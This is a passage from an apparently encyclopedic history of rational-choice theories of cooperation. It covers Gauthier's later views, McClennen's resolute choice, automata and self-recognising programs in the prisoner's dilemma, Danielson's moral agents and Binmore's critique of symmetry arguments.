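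According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier had abandoned several key points of *Morals by Agreement* by 1993. He came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong place to start, and that a theory of cooperation should deal with assurance games, in which each player is glad to cooperate if he can trust the others to do the same. Wolf's dilemma is one such game. Gauthier also wrote less about maximizing utility and more about plans, intentions and trust, and drew on McClennen's work.

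"Assure and Threaten" (1994) belongs to this period. Gauthier no longer held that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that was worth having. He now asked whether, when the time comes to act, the agent will do better by going through with his assurance or threat than he would have done if he had never given it. The results for some earlier cases are:

| Act | Result of going through with it | Result of never having undertaken it | Passes the test |
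|---|---|---|---|
| **The traveller pays the driver** | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Yes |
| **The winner drinks Kavka's toxin** | $990,000 | $0 | Yes |
| **The threatener punishes resistance** | −10 | 0 | No |
| **The nation retaliates** | −120 | −10 on average | No |

The test supports keeping promises but not carrying out failed threats, which reverses Gauthier's view of deterrence. In Schelling's threat game, a threatener benefits from a known disposition to punish, but a threatener who accepts the test can't have that disposition. An agent can therefore do worse by following the revised theory than by having the disposition with the highest expected utility, which is the fault Gauthier originally found with egoism.

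The test also doesn't handle all of Parfit's cases. Under the test, the man on the island should hand over the coconut if he would have been alive, though enslaved, without his disposition to ignore threats. But in Parfit's later version, the man would have died sooner without the disposition. Dying for the coconut therefore still leaves him better off than if he had never acquired the disposition, and the test gives him no reason to comply.

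### Pareto-optimization

In his last version of the theory, Gauthier gave up deriving cooperation from maximization. *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (Gauthier 2013) argues that the standard for a rational outcome is Pareto-optimality instead. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Rational agents should cooperate to bring about an agreed optimal outcome, rather than each choosing the best reply to what the others do. They need no such agreement where self-interest already leads to an optimal outcome, as in an ideal market. *Reason and Pareto‐Optimization* (Browne 2017) examines this as a new theory of rational choice.

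Optimality rules out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because both players prefer mutual cooperation. It still allows the outcomes in which one player exploits the other, since any change from those would hurt the exploiter. Gauthier therefore needs a social contract to settle which optimal outcome the players should aim for.

The new theory avoids MacIntosh's dilemma because an agent who aims at the agreed outcome has no separate maximizing standard that would require her to drop her disposition at the last moment. But Gauthier had claimed in 1983 to defeat the egoist "on his own ground", and the new theory no longer gives the egoist a reason, based on his own premises, to aim at optimality. Uzan-Milofsky had already argued against Gauthier's work of the 1990s that agents who seek mutual advantage are impartial from the start, so that Gauthier's definition of full rationality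 contains the morality he meant to derive from it.

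## McClennen's resolute choice, 1985 to 1997

Gauthier's constrained maximizer adopts a disposition to cooperate, but once her partner has cooperated she seems to have good reason to drop it. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought theorists were wrong to treat this later choice as a new problem in which only the remaining payoffs matter. He held that a rational agent can treat it as one step in a plan, and take that step even if the agent would refuse it on its own. He introduced the idea in a 1985 chapter and applied it to Gauthier's theory in 1988. McClennen (1990) developed it fully in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

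### A gamble in two stages

The book is mainly about people whose attitudes to risk don't fit the standard theory of expected utility. Suppose that 34 of the 100 tickets in a lottery are winners. A winner can choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33/34 chance of $2,500 and a 1/34 chance of nothing. Many people would take the certain money. Before the draw, however, planning to take the money gives a 34% chance of $2,400, while planning to gamble gives a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the gamble. They will probably win nothing either way, so the larger prize seems worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower.

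Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. If a winner prefers the certain money, then u($2,400) > 33/34 × u($2,500). Multiplying both sides by 34/100 gives

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500),

so before the draw he must also prefer the plan of taking the $2,400. The pattern is a version of a paradox by the economist Maurice Allais. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, credits Howard Raiffa with showing in 1968 that people with such preferences will plan one thing and do another when the choice comes in two stages.

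A myopic chooser plans to gamble if his ticket wins, but then takes the $2,400 instead. A trader can exploit him. Suppose he holds a ticket that pays $2,400 if it wins, and would pay $10 to act on each preference. Before the draw, he pays $10 to exchange his ticket for one whose prize is the gamble. If it wins, he pays another $10 to swap the gamble for the $2,400. He ends up with $2,380 if the ticket wins and loses $10 if it doesn't. If he had refused to trade, he would have had $2,400 or nothing.

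A sophisticated chooser foresees that he would take the certain money, so he rules out the plan to gamble and refuses the first exchange. This protects him from the trader but leaves him with the prospect he likes less. If someone offers to hold him to the gamble for $5, he may well pay. A resolute chooser plans to gamble and does so if his ticket wins.

| Chooser | Plan before the draw | Choice after winning | Prospect before the draw |
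|---|---|---|---|
| **Myopic** | Gamble | Takes $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, less anything paid to the trader |
| **Sophisticated, unbound** | Take $2,400 | Takes $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| **Sophisticated, bound** | Gamble | Has to gamble | 33% chance of $2,500, less $5 in any event |
| **Resolute** | Gamble | Gambles | 33% chance of $2,500 |

In the book's chapter *Connections* (1990), McClennen discusses his debt to earlier work. The distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice goes back to a 1956 article by the economist Robert Strotz on consumers who overvalue the near future.

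### Giving up separability

McClennen put forward several conditions that rational choice over time might have to meet. Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains the three that matter most:

- **Dynamic consistency.** If a plan is acceptable at the start and nothing unforeseen happens, the rest of it is still acceptable later.
- **Agreement between one choice and several.** An agent aims for the same outcome whether he settles everything at once or chooses step by step.
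- **Separability.** The rest of a plan is acceptable at a later point only if the agent would choose it there as a brand new problem.

Expected utility maximizers with stable preferences satisfy all three conditions. The myopic chooser violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser would gamble if he had to make a binding choice before the draw, but not if he can choose again after winning, so he violates the condition that a single choice made in advance should agree with choices made step by step. The resolute chooser violates separability, because he gambles after winning although he would take the $2,400 if someone offered him the same choice with no draw before it.

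The economist Peter Hammond had argued in 1988 that people who depart from expected utility theory get into trouble in cases like the lottery, so rational agents must follow the theory. According to Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen agreed that the theory's main axioms follow from the conditions taken together. But this is a reason to accept the axioms only if one has to accept every condition, and he thought separability was optional. The economist Mark Machina had reached a similar position in 1989.

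McClennen used a practical test, under which a condition is a requirement of rationality only if violating it leads an agent to choose means insufficient for his ends. The resolute chooser violates separability without ending up worse off, whereas the sophisticated chooser respects it and has to accept a worse prospect or pay $5. But this comparison uses the preferences the chooser had before the draw. Once his ticket has won, he would rather have the certain $2,400 that an unbound sophisticated chooser gets. McClennen therefore needed a reason for the later chooser to cooperate as well.

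### The game of 1985

The 1985 chapter "Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice", which Yudkowsky cited in 2010, includes a game that makes such a reason easier to see. Row moves first, and Column sees that move before making his own. Row's payoff comes first in each cell, and the labels are added here.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row trusts Column** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
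| **Row plays safe** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by defecting whatever Row has done, getting 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 1. Row knows this, so he expects 1 from trusting and 2 from playing safe. He plays safe, and each gets 2, when Row could have had 4 and Column 3.

Column can't blame Row for this. In a prisoner's dilemma both players are tempted to exploit each other, but here Row would gladly trust Column if Column were going to cooperate. Column loses the payoff of 3 only because Row knows Column is ready to maximize his own payoff at the last move. Column would gain by paying anything less than 1 for a contract that bound him to cooperate. If he is resolute and Row knows it, he gets the same result without paying.

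McClennen made the same point about Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast before his ship passes the Sirens. *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma* (Haji, 1989) quotes passages in which McClennen lists the resources this takes: wax for the sailors' ears, good rope, and an arrangement with the first mate. McClennen thinks Ulysses would have done better to resolve to sail past and then do it. A resolution would be useless if the song overpowered him, but McClennen's claim concerns a Ulysses whose preferences change but who can still control what he does.

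### Earlier and later selves

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, used this idea to rebuild Gauthier's theory. Gauthier justified a disposition by its utility and then had to explain why acts that don't maximize utility are rational. McClennen dropped the separate choice of a disposition. He treated the self who makes a plan and the later self who has to carry it out as facing a coordination problem, much like Row and Column. If others know that the later self is ready to defect, they won't make the agreement, and both selves lose.

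In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper illustrates this with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up, and so is thinking of having her dentist wire her jaw shut.

| | Keeps to the diet | Has her jaw wired | Abandons the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irene when she plans** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Irene when she has to diet** | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If the earlier Irene can't rely on the later one, she goes to the dentist, and their payoffs are 4 and 1. If the later Irene keeps to the diet unaided, they get 5 and 3. The later Irene would still rather abandon the diet, but if she were ready to do so, the earlier Irene would have gone to the dentist.

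As Lotito explains, McClennen thought an agent could plausibly be resolute when failing to be would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off. This condition narrows the theory considerably. Like Gauthier's 1994 test, it covers Parfit's traveller and the person offered a million dollars to intend to drink Kavka's toxin, but not Schelling's threatener once the victim has resisted.

The lottery only partly qualifies. If the earlier self would otherwise have paid $5 to be bound, the winner has to gamble either way and is glad to have saved the money. If nobody sells such a contract, the winner would otherwise take the certain $2,400, which they prefer to the gamble, so resoluteness benefits only the earlier self.

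Mutual benefit may also leave open which plan to follow. Lotito extended resolute choice to games in which two players take turns, and found some with two outcomes that both players prefer to the result of sophisticated play. Players who resolve to do better still have to choose between those outcomes. She suggested adding a theory of bargaining, which Gauthier also needed when there were several ways to cooperate.

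### Whether a past plan is a reason

Resolute choice faces the same objection as Gauthier's dispositions. Once Row has trusted him, Column gets 4 by defecting or 3 by cooperating, and it is hard to see why having made a plan would give him a reason to take the smaller payoff.

McClennen could reply that this objection assumes separability, the condition in dispute. Saying that only the remaining payoffs can matter restates the condition without defending it. But this reply shows only that the objection is not decisive, and McClennen still had to explain why the plan matters.

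McClennen's explanation was that planning saves resources. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* describes the 1997 version of this argument, in which coordination over time saves things the agent values both when he plans and when he acts. An agent who can't rely on himself has to keep using resources to bind himself, for example with rope or contracts. McClennen thought sophisticated choice was good advice for such an agent, but he regarded it as a theory for the imperfectly rational. He wrote in 1997 that weakness of will is a "sign of imperfect rationality".

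The comparison with weakness of will is of limited help, because we can call Column weak only if we already believe that he should carry out the plan. A weak-willed dieter gives in although she thinks she should hold out, whereas Column may be able to cooperate but see no point in it. McClennen's case therefore depends on the practical advantages of resoluteness.

### Whether the agent's preferences have changed

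Haji argued that resolute players cooperate only because they are not in a real prisoner's dilemma. A player whose strongest preference is to carry out a cooperative plan no longer has the preferences that define the dilemma. The player could instead keep those preferences and act against them, but McClennen ruled this out because he held that an agent's choices reveal his preferences.

McClennen replied by distinguishing preferences for outcomes from preferences for actions. A prisoner who cares about his partner's sentence ranks the outcomes differently, so he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. A resolute prisoner ranks them in the usual way and wants as few years in jail as possible. But he rejects the assumption that his preferences among actions must follow from his ranking of outcomes considered apart from the plan. On this account he always does what he most prefers, so McClennen called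 "constrained maximizer" a slightly misleading name for him.

The distinction is substantive. If someone offered Column a choice between payoffs of 4 and 3 that wasn't part of a plan, he would take the 4. A person who had come to value cooperation itself, as in MacIntosh's solution to Gauthier's problem, would assign different payoffs to the outcomes. The distinction describes how a resolute agent could cooperate while still being in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't establish that his preference for carrying out the plan is rational. McClennen conceded that many preferences that vary with context are irrational, such as those that depend on how a question is worded, but he defended this one on the ground that it is useful.

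Haji also denied that resolute players do better than straightforward maximizers. He calculated that if two prisoners can read each other so well that their choices match 99% of the time, straightforward maximizers would stay silent too.

This is EDT's calculation for psychological twins, which a causal theorist would reject. It also doesn't help Column in the 1985 game, because Column chooses after learning Row's move. McClennen did accept that resoluteness is unnecessary in some games. If two players can keep revising their announced choices until both are satisfied, and a referee then carries the choices out, neither can profit from defecting alone, and ordinary maximizers will cooperate.

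### Whether success justifies a way of choosing

Even if resolute choosers get more of what they want, it may not follow that their way of choosing is rational. Verbeek discusses an argument by the philosopher David Velleman, who thought that we have to discover the correct way to choose and can't settle it by asking which way would benefit us. If we pick a procedure because it brings success, we are already relying on a view about how to choose, which is what we set out to justify.

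Verbeek hesitated to call this circular, since a pragmatist will say that a procedure only needs to bring success. Instead, he compared choosing with believing. A belief's truth doesn't settle whether it was rational to hold, since careful people can reach false beliefs and careless people true ones. If action is similar, a choice's success doesn't settle whether it was rational either.

Gauthier had rejected the comparison. Someone can recognize that an ill-supported belief would improve his life, as a citizen of Stalin's Russia might recognize that he would be safer if he believed the Communist Party. But Gauthier held that nobody can recognize, when he acts, that his life will go better if he ignores procedures aimed at success. Verbeek answered that Gauthier was judging belief by the wrong standard. Belief aims at truth, so we should ask whether someone could recognize that he would have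 more true beliefs if he ignored the evidence. He could not, because whatever enabled him to recognize this would itself be evidence.

Verbeek's reply restores the comparison and weakens the claim that resoluteness must be rational because resolute agents do better. It weakens McClennen's case against separability less, since defenders of separability often appeal to success themselves, arguing that agents who violate it end up badly off by their own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that this kind of appeal fails for a related condition at the core of expected utility theory, and that rationality therefore permits more than the theory allows.

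### When the earlier plan should not prevail

Gauthier had called McClennen's book "groundbreaking" in *Assure and Threaten*, and in 1997 he published a paper on it, "Resolute Choice and Rational Deliberation: A Critique and a Defense". Verbeek borrows an example from Gauthier's paper about Mark, a boy who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark expects to change too, and dreads it. He could resolve to keep away from girls, or enrol in an all-male military boarding school, which he would hate.

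If the older Mark would like the military school least, his two selves rank the options as Irene's do. Keeping the resolution is better for both selves than the school, so a test of mutual benefit favours it. But hardly anyone thinks that Mark should keep it. Verbeek says that Mark should do nothing and let his preferences change, either because the boy's preferences are ill-informed or because new values are a normal part of growing up. He also reads McClennen's restriction more strictly, as requiring both selves to agree on the best outcome, but that reading would exclude Irene as well as Mark.

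Verbeek thinks other cases favour other ways of choosing. Someone tempted to try an addictive drug for a while and then stop should be sophisticated and never start, because stopping may take more willpower than he will have. Verbeek's example in favour of resoluteness is a woman who wants to minimize the greatest regret she might feel. She can take lottery B now or go on to a choice between A and C, and she doesn't know how likely the three possible events are. Her regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same event.

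| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret with A, B and C | Greatest regret with A and C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| **B** | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| **C** | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

A is best at the start. Once the chooser has passed up B, C is better than A if she compares only those two. Yet she can still regret not having taken B, so Verbeek thinks she should keep counting it and stick to A. Because regret concerns options that are no longer available, it gives her a reason to look back that doesn't depend on resoluteness making her better off. Column has no such reason in the 1985 game, where he cares only about his payoff.

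### Current views

Philosophers now accept resoluteness more readily as a response to temptation than in cases like Kavka's toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), revised in May 2025, compares the toxin with Warren Quinn's "self-torturer". He wears a device that passes a current through his body, and each week he can earn $10,000 by turning it up one step. He can't feel any single step, but he can never permanently turn the device back down, and after enough steps he will be in agony. Philosophers widely agree that he should stop at some point, even though one more step always looks worthwhile. McClennen and Gauthier held that it is also rational to drink the toxin, but there is no such agreement about this, and some philosophers count the conclusion against their view.

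The philosopher Michael Bratman also defended keeping to plans, but he thought it mattered whether the agent would later regret abandoning them. The self-torturer would regret going on, whereas someone who has collected the million and not drunk the toxin has little to regret. In 2014 and 2018 Bratman moved away from the claim that a rational agent acts against his current preferences. He suggested instead that an agent with a good plan may be under rational pressure to change those preferences. This is closer to what Haji thought resolute players were really doing.

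Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation requires a plan. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web has to stop in time to finish the memo, but he doesn't have to stop at any particular second. He only has to pass up what would be best at the moment often enough to finish, whether or not he chose a stopping time beforehand.

Others continue to develop the case for resoluteness. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), Andreou examines arguments that a rational agent can act against the preferences of the moment. Some hold that it is rational not to reconsider a settled plan, while others, like Gauthier's and McClennen's, appeal to the benefits of deliberating in a certain way. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) closely resembles resolute choice because it also assesses acts by plans ranked from an earlier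 standpoint.

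## Players modelled as automata and computer programs, 1984 to 1992

Gauthier's cooperators and McClennen's resolute agents benefit from their dispositions only if other people can predict their choices, but neither theory specifies exactly what others would see. During the 1980s, several economists and mathematicians modelled players as machines with fully specified decision rules. Most studied long repeated games between machines with limited memory, which observe each other's moves but not each other's design. A few considered programs that receive the opponent's code before a single game, which is much closer to what Gauthier had in mind.

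### Machines that lose count

According to the standard argument, two players who know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times will defect in every round. Neither can punish a last-round defection, so both defect then. They therefore have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) avoids this conclusion by limiting how complicated the players' strategies can be.

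Neyman's players are finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move and determines which state comes next, depending on what the other player does. This one has two states and starts in the first:

| State | Move | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | Cooperate | Stay friendly | Become hostile |
| **Hostile** | Defect | Stay hostile | Stay hostile |

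Two of these automata cooperate in all 100 rounds and, with Hofstadter's payoffs, get 300 each. An opponent that defected only in the last round would get 302. But as long as both cooperate, it receives the same input every round, so it can count to the hundredth only by passing through 100 different states. An automaton with 98 states has to defect by round 98 if it defects at all. It then gets at most 5 + 1 + 1 in the last three rounds, instead of the 9 it would get by cooperating. If neither player can have more than 98 states, neither gains by changing strategy, so steady cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

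Neyman showed that cooperation is possible even for machines with many more states than there are rounds. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states the theorem exactly. For any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoffs are within 1/k of those for mutual cooperation. But once the machines are allowed more states than a certain exponential function of T, the only equilibria are those of unlimited players, who always defect.

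Machines that could count to T must be made to use their states for something else. The economist Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, describes equilibria in which the players begin by sending each other messages, coded as moves, and each has to repeat the other's message correctly or face defection for the rest of the game. Remembering the message uses up states that could have counted rounds. Rubinstein found this artificial. He also doubted that a limited ability to count explains why people cooperate in such games, since he thought they would cooperate even in a short game they had plenty of time to analyse. In his view, people don't routinely reason backwards from the last round.

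Rubinstein had earlier shown, in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), that memory limits can also undermine cooperation. In his game, which never ends, each player cares first about the average payoff and then about using an automaton with as few states as possible. When two of the automata in the table meet, neither ever enters its hostile state, so each player can save a state by deleting it. But an automaton without the hostile state always cooperates, and the other player can exploit it. Rubinstein proved that steady cooperation is never a solution of this game. With his payoffs, mutual cooperation would give each player 2 and mutual defection 0. Players can still do better than 0 by taking turns to exploit each other, which gives them 1 each on average if they alternate equally. The threats that sustain this arrangement use only states that the machines need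 anyway.

This result depends on how the model treats memory. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, found that if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players can choose their automata at random, every payoff possible in ordinary endlessly repeated games becomes possible again. Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, replaced the automata with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which can also write on an unlimited tape.

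### A program that recognizes itself

All these machines learn about their opponents only from past moves. In one of Axelrod's tournaments, a program by J. Graaskamp used the first 56 moves to test whether it was playing a copy of itself. A one-shot game has no past moves. The game theorist Ken Binmore suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a text as a single number, so each player could read the other's complete program.

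J. V. Howard, of the London School of Economics, took up this suggestion in 1988. He imagined a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's code as data and then plays the prisoner's dilemma against it once. The obvious way for a program to predict its opponent's move is to run the opponent's code, but if both programs do this, neither finishes, because each runs the other running it.

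Howard's solution was a program called MIRROR that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. MIRROR doesn't have to predict anything, but it needs access to its own text to make the comparison. It can't store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Instead, it stores only its instructions and uses the stored text twice to reconstruct its full text.

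He wrote it out in BASIC, a simple programming language with numbered lines. Lines 10 to 180 contain the instructions. Lines 190 to 360 repeat the text of those 18 lines, each after the word DATA, which makes the computer store the text instead of carrying it out. For example, line 70 adds 10 to a counter, and line 250 stores the text of line 70. Line 370 is the word END. The program compares itself with its opponent as follows:

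1. Set the counter to 0 and go to the top of the stored text.
2. Add 10 to the counter, then read the next line of the opponent's program and the next line of the stored text.
3. Put the counter's number in front of the stored line. If the result differs from the opponent's line, report a different program and stop.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the stored text runs out. The opponent's lines 10 to 180 must then be the same as the program's own instructions.
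5. Go back to the top of the stored text without resetting the counter and repeat the comparison, this time putting the word DATA after each number. The opponent's lines 190 to 360 must then store the same text.
6. Check that the opponent's next line is number 370 and reads END. If so, report the same program.

In Howard's version of the dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another, each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Gauthier's constrained maximizers needed to be common, or very good at judging whether others would cooperate, to do better than cheats. MIRROR never mistakes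 a defector for a copy of itself, so even two copies among eight defectors would do better, with 10 points each against 9.

The dominance argument for defecting still holds for any single game between programs already entered in the tournament. It doesn't hold for a person choosing which program to enter, because MIRROR's move depends on that choice. Against MIRROR, entering another MIRROR earns 2 and entering a program that always defects earns 1. If both players enter MIRROR, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Howard therefore reached Hofstadter's result for twins without assuming that rational players consider only outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. His result requires programs that can verify they are twins, whereas Hofstadter's friends had to guess.

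Howard presented the tournament as a way of making sense of the symmetry argument. His references include Hofstadter's column of June 1983 and a 1980 article by Kavka on Newcomb's problem. R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had already established the result independently and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard learned of this just before his article went to press and added a note to say so.

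### Programs that are almost alike

MIRROR's test is so strict that an extra space in one line makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Howard considered how to cooperate more widely without becoming open to exploitation a real problem. One of his suggestions was to compare only the part of each program that decides what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, so that programs that differed in everything else could cooperate. That suggestion also answers the objection that two copies of the same program are really one player, so that there is no game between them.

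The programs don't have to resemble each other. Howard noted that one could write two programs that recognize and cooperate with each other but don't recognize themselves. Mikio Nakayama later extended Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with a class of similar programs as well as exact copies.

Rubinstein's 1998 book applies the idea to other two-player games. An agreed outcome is enforceable if each player has a punishing move, one that would leave the other no better off than under the agreement, whatever the other did. Each player can enter a program that carries out the agreement if the opponent's program is the agreed one and otherwise makes the punishing move. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is enforceable because a player who faces defection gets at most 1 in Hofstadter's table. An outcome in which only one player defects is not enforceable,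 because the cooperator would get 0 and can always get at least 1 by defecting. Moshe Tennenholtz proved a more general theorem of this kind in 2004.

### No best reply to every program

Recognizing a copy is much easier than being rational in the usual sense, which requires a good reply to any opponent. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, argued that the foundations of game theory were unsettled, and easily named at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games in which moves can reveal information. The second part of his paper, Binmore (1988), explored what it would mean for rational players to be computing machines. Rubinstein credits many of the ideas in his account of what such players can't compute to Binmore and to Luca Anderlini, who published on the subject in 1990.

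Suppose two players each choose *a* or *b* and get something only if they choose the same. We want a program, Matcher, that reads any opponent's program and makes the same choice as it. Someone can then write a program called Contrary:

1. It works out its own full text from a stored copy of its instructions, much as Howard's program does.
2. It runs Matcher on this text to find out what Matcher will choose against it.
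3. It chooses the other option.

If Matcher reaches an answer, Contrary chooses differently, so Matcher fails. Contrary gets nothing either, but Matcher was supposed to reply well to every program, including those that play badly. Alan Turing used a similar construction to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will finish.

Matcher might also run forever. Contrary, which is waiting for Matcher's answer, then runs forever too, and the result depends on which choices the rules assign to players who never answer. If the rules assign *a* to Matcher and *b* to Contrary, the choices differ again, so no program can give the best reply to every opponent. But if the rules assign *b* to both, a suitable Matcher can simply run its opponent and copy the answer. If the opponent never answers, neither does Matcher, and both are assigned *b*. Rubinstein pointed out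 that the usual description of a game omits this rule, although the existence of a perfectly rational player can depend on it.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma doesn't cause this difficulty, because defecting is the best reply to either move. A program that always defects therefore always plays the best reply, yet it gets 1 from MIRROR where another MIRROR would get 2. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that the difficulty returns when the game is repeated and future payoffs are discounted, because a program can then carry out some strategies to which no program can play a best reply.

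Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, looked for conditions under which rational play is still possible. If the players know each other's algorithms, they can play rationally as long as they face only certain solvable games and opponents whose algorithms are also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but each set needs its own algorithm, and none is rational on all of them. Rubinstein doubted that we can learn much about real reasoning from the lack of a universal algorithm. He thought limits on time, memory and machine size raise more interesting problems.

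Howard's tournament already had a time limit, which forces every program to answer but gives faster ones an advantage. He imagined a program on a fast computer that can always predict a slow opponent's move in time and then makes the same move. The slow program is in the chooser's position in Newcomb's problem. Although defecting dominates, its author should make it cooperate, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. The predictor is accurate because it runs the chooser's own program, as in the cases Yudkowsky later discussed. An even faster computer could predict the predictor, and Howard concluded that there would be no "godlike program" above all the others.

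### Danielson's moral agents

Programs written as constrained maximizers could wait forever for each other's decision, the problem MacIntosh had noticed in Gauthier's theory. Rubinstein adds that a rule of cooperating if and only if the opponent cooperates doesn't determine what two players who follow it will do. They follow the rule whether both cooperate or both defect. Checking the text of the opponent's program, as MIRROR does, avoids both problems.

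In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson turned Gauthier's theory into a tournament between programs. Like Gauthier and McClennen, he held that rational agents can accept moral constraints. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that Danielson wrote the agents in Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, so that they could read each other's strategies. The agents met only once. Danielson did not count cooperation in repeated games as moral, because the players hope to profit from it later.

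Danielson found that the constrained maximizer, which he called a conditional cooperator, forgoes a gain by cooperating with unconditional cooperators, which would cooperate even if it defected. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on its own, and defects against all others. It therefore does better than the conditional cooperator against unconditional cooperators and equally well against every other kind of opponent.

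The difference also affects how well egoists do. Suppose that a group contains four unconditional cooperators, three straightforward maximizers and three of either Gauthier's or Danielson's agents, and that everyone plays everyone else once for Hofstadter's payoffs. The total for each player is:

| | With conditional cooperators | With reciprocal cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 18 | 9 |
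| **Straightforward maximizer** | 25 | 25 |
| **Conditional or reciprocal cooperator** | 21 | 29 |

Gauthier's agents do worse than the egoists here, because only the egoists exploit the unconditional cooperators. Danielson's agents exploit them too, and do better than the egoists. He argued that conditional cooperators indirectly support egoists by sustaining the unconditional cooperators they exploit, whereas reciprocal cooperators would drive both egoists and unconditional cooperators out of a population in which successful strategies spread. However, the unconditional cooperators score lowest in both columns, so they would decline even among Gauthier's agents as long as egoists were present.

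Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster", and Danielson devoted a chapter to the charge. Philipps sided with Gauthier and compared Danielson's argument to a farmer killing all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes starve. Applied to people, it would mean getting rid of the weak to deprive the wicked of prey. Philipps concluded that Danielson had failed to derive morality from rationality. The tournament is still a fair test of Gauthier's claim to have found the disposition that a rational egoist would choose. If everyone can read everyone else and some people cooperate unconditionally, an egoist would do better to choose the reciprocal cooperator's disposition.

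Danielson also had his agents play Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs are like those of the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst result for both players. With Hofstadter's numbers, a player whose opponent defects would get 1 by giving way and 0 by defecting. An agent that always defects therefore gets 5 if its opponent can read its program and makes the best reply. Philipps noted that the successful strategy in this game is to be tough with the soft and soft with the tough. A bully can thus benefit from being readable as easily as a cooperator can, much as Schelling's house buyer benefited from the enforceable bet.

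## Game theorists' case against symmetry and readable dispositions, and the replies, from 1990

Binmore suggested studying players who can read each other's programs, but he didn't think this gave ordinary players of the prisoner's dilemma a reason to cooperate. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he rejected all the best-known arguments for cooperating in the one-shot game, including the argument from symmetry, which he named the fallacy of the twins, and the appeal to dispositions that others can read. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the standard analysis of the game trivial and wonders why some scholars feel such a need to deny the obvious.

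### Holding the other player's choice fixed

Binmore can accept that two rational players in the same position will choose alike, and so will get either 3 each or 1 each with Hofstadter's payoffs. But he denies that a player can find the rational choice by comparing those two results.

Suppose that cooperating is the rational choice and that both players know it. Each then expects the other to cooperate. To test her choice, a player has to ask what she would get by defecting instead, which is 5. A rational player would therefore defect once she expected her partner to cooperate, so cooperating can't be the rational choice. Now suppose that the rational choice is to defect. Cooperating instead would lower a player's payoff from 1 to 0, so she has no reason to change. Only defection passes the test, so the players do choose alike, and they get 1 each.

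Hofstadter would object that the 5 is unattainable, since a partner who reasons the same way will defect too. But the players choose alike only because both are rational. If a player supposes that cooperation is rational and then imagines defecting, she is imagining a mistake, and her partner's rationality gives her no reason to think he would make it too.

Binmore agrees that cooperating would be right for twins who could not help acting alike. They could never reach the outcomes worth 5 and 0, so each would choose only between 3 and 1. That is a one-person decision, not a prisoner's dilemma.

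As a child, Binmore heard a version of the symmetry argument from his mother, who would ask him what would happen if everybody behaved as he did. He would silently answer, "I am not everybody; I am just me". He thinks that Kant's categorical imperative and Spinoza's argument against treachery fail for the same reason. He allows that the fact that everybody is doing something is sometimes an excellent reason to do it too, as when people choose which side of the road to drive on. In his review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore credits Rapoport, who entered the winning program in Axelrod's tournaments of repeated games, with inventing the "Symmetry Fallacy".

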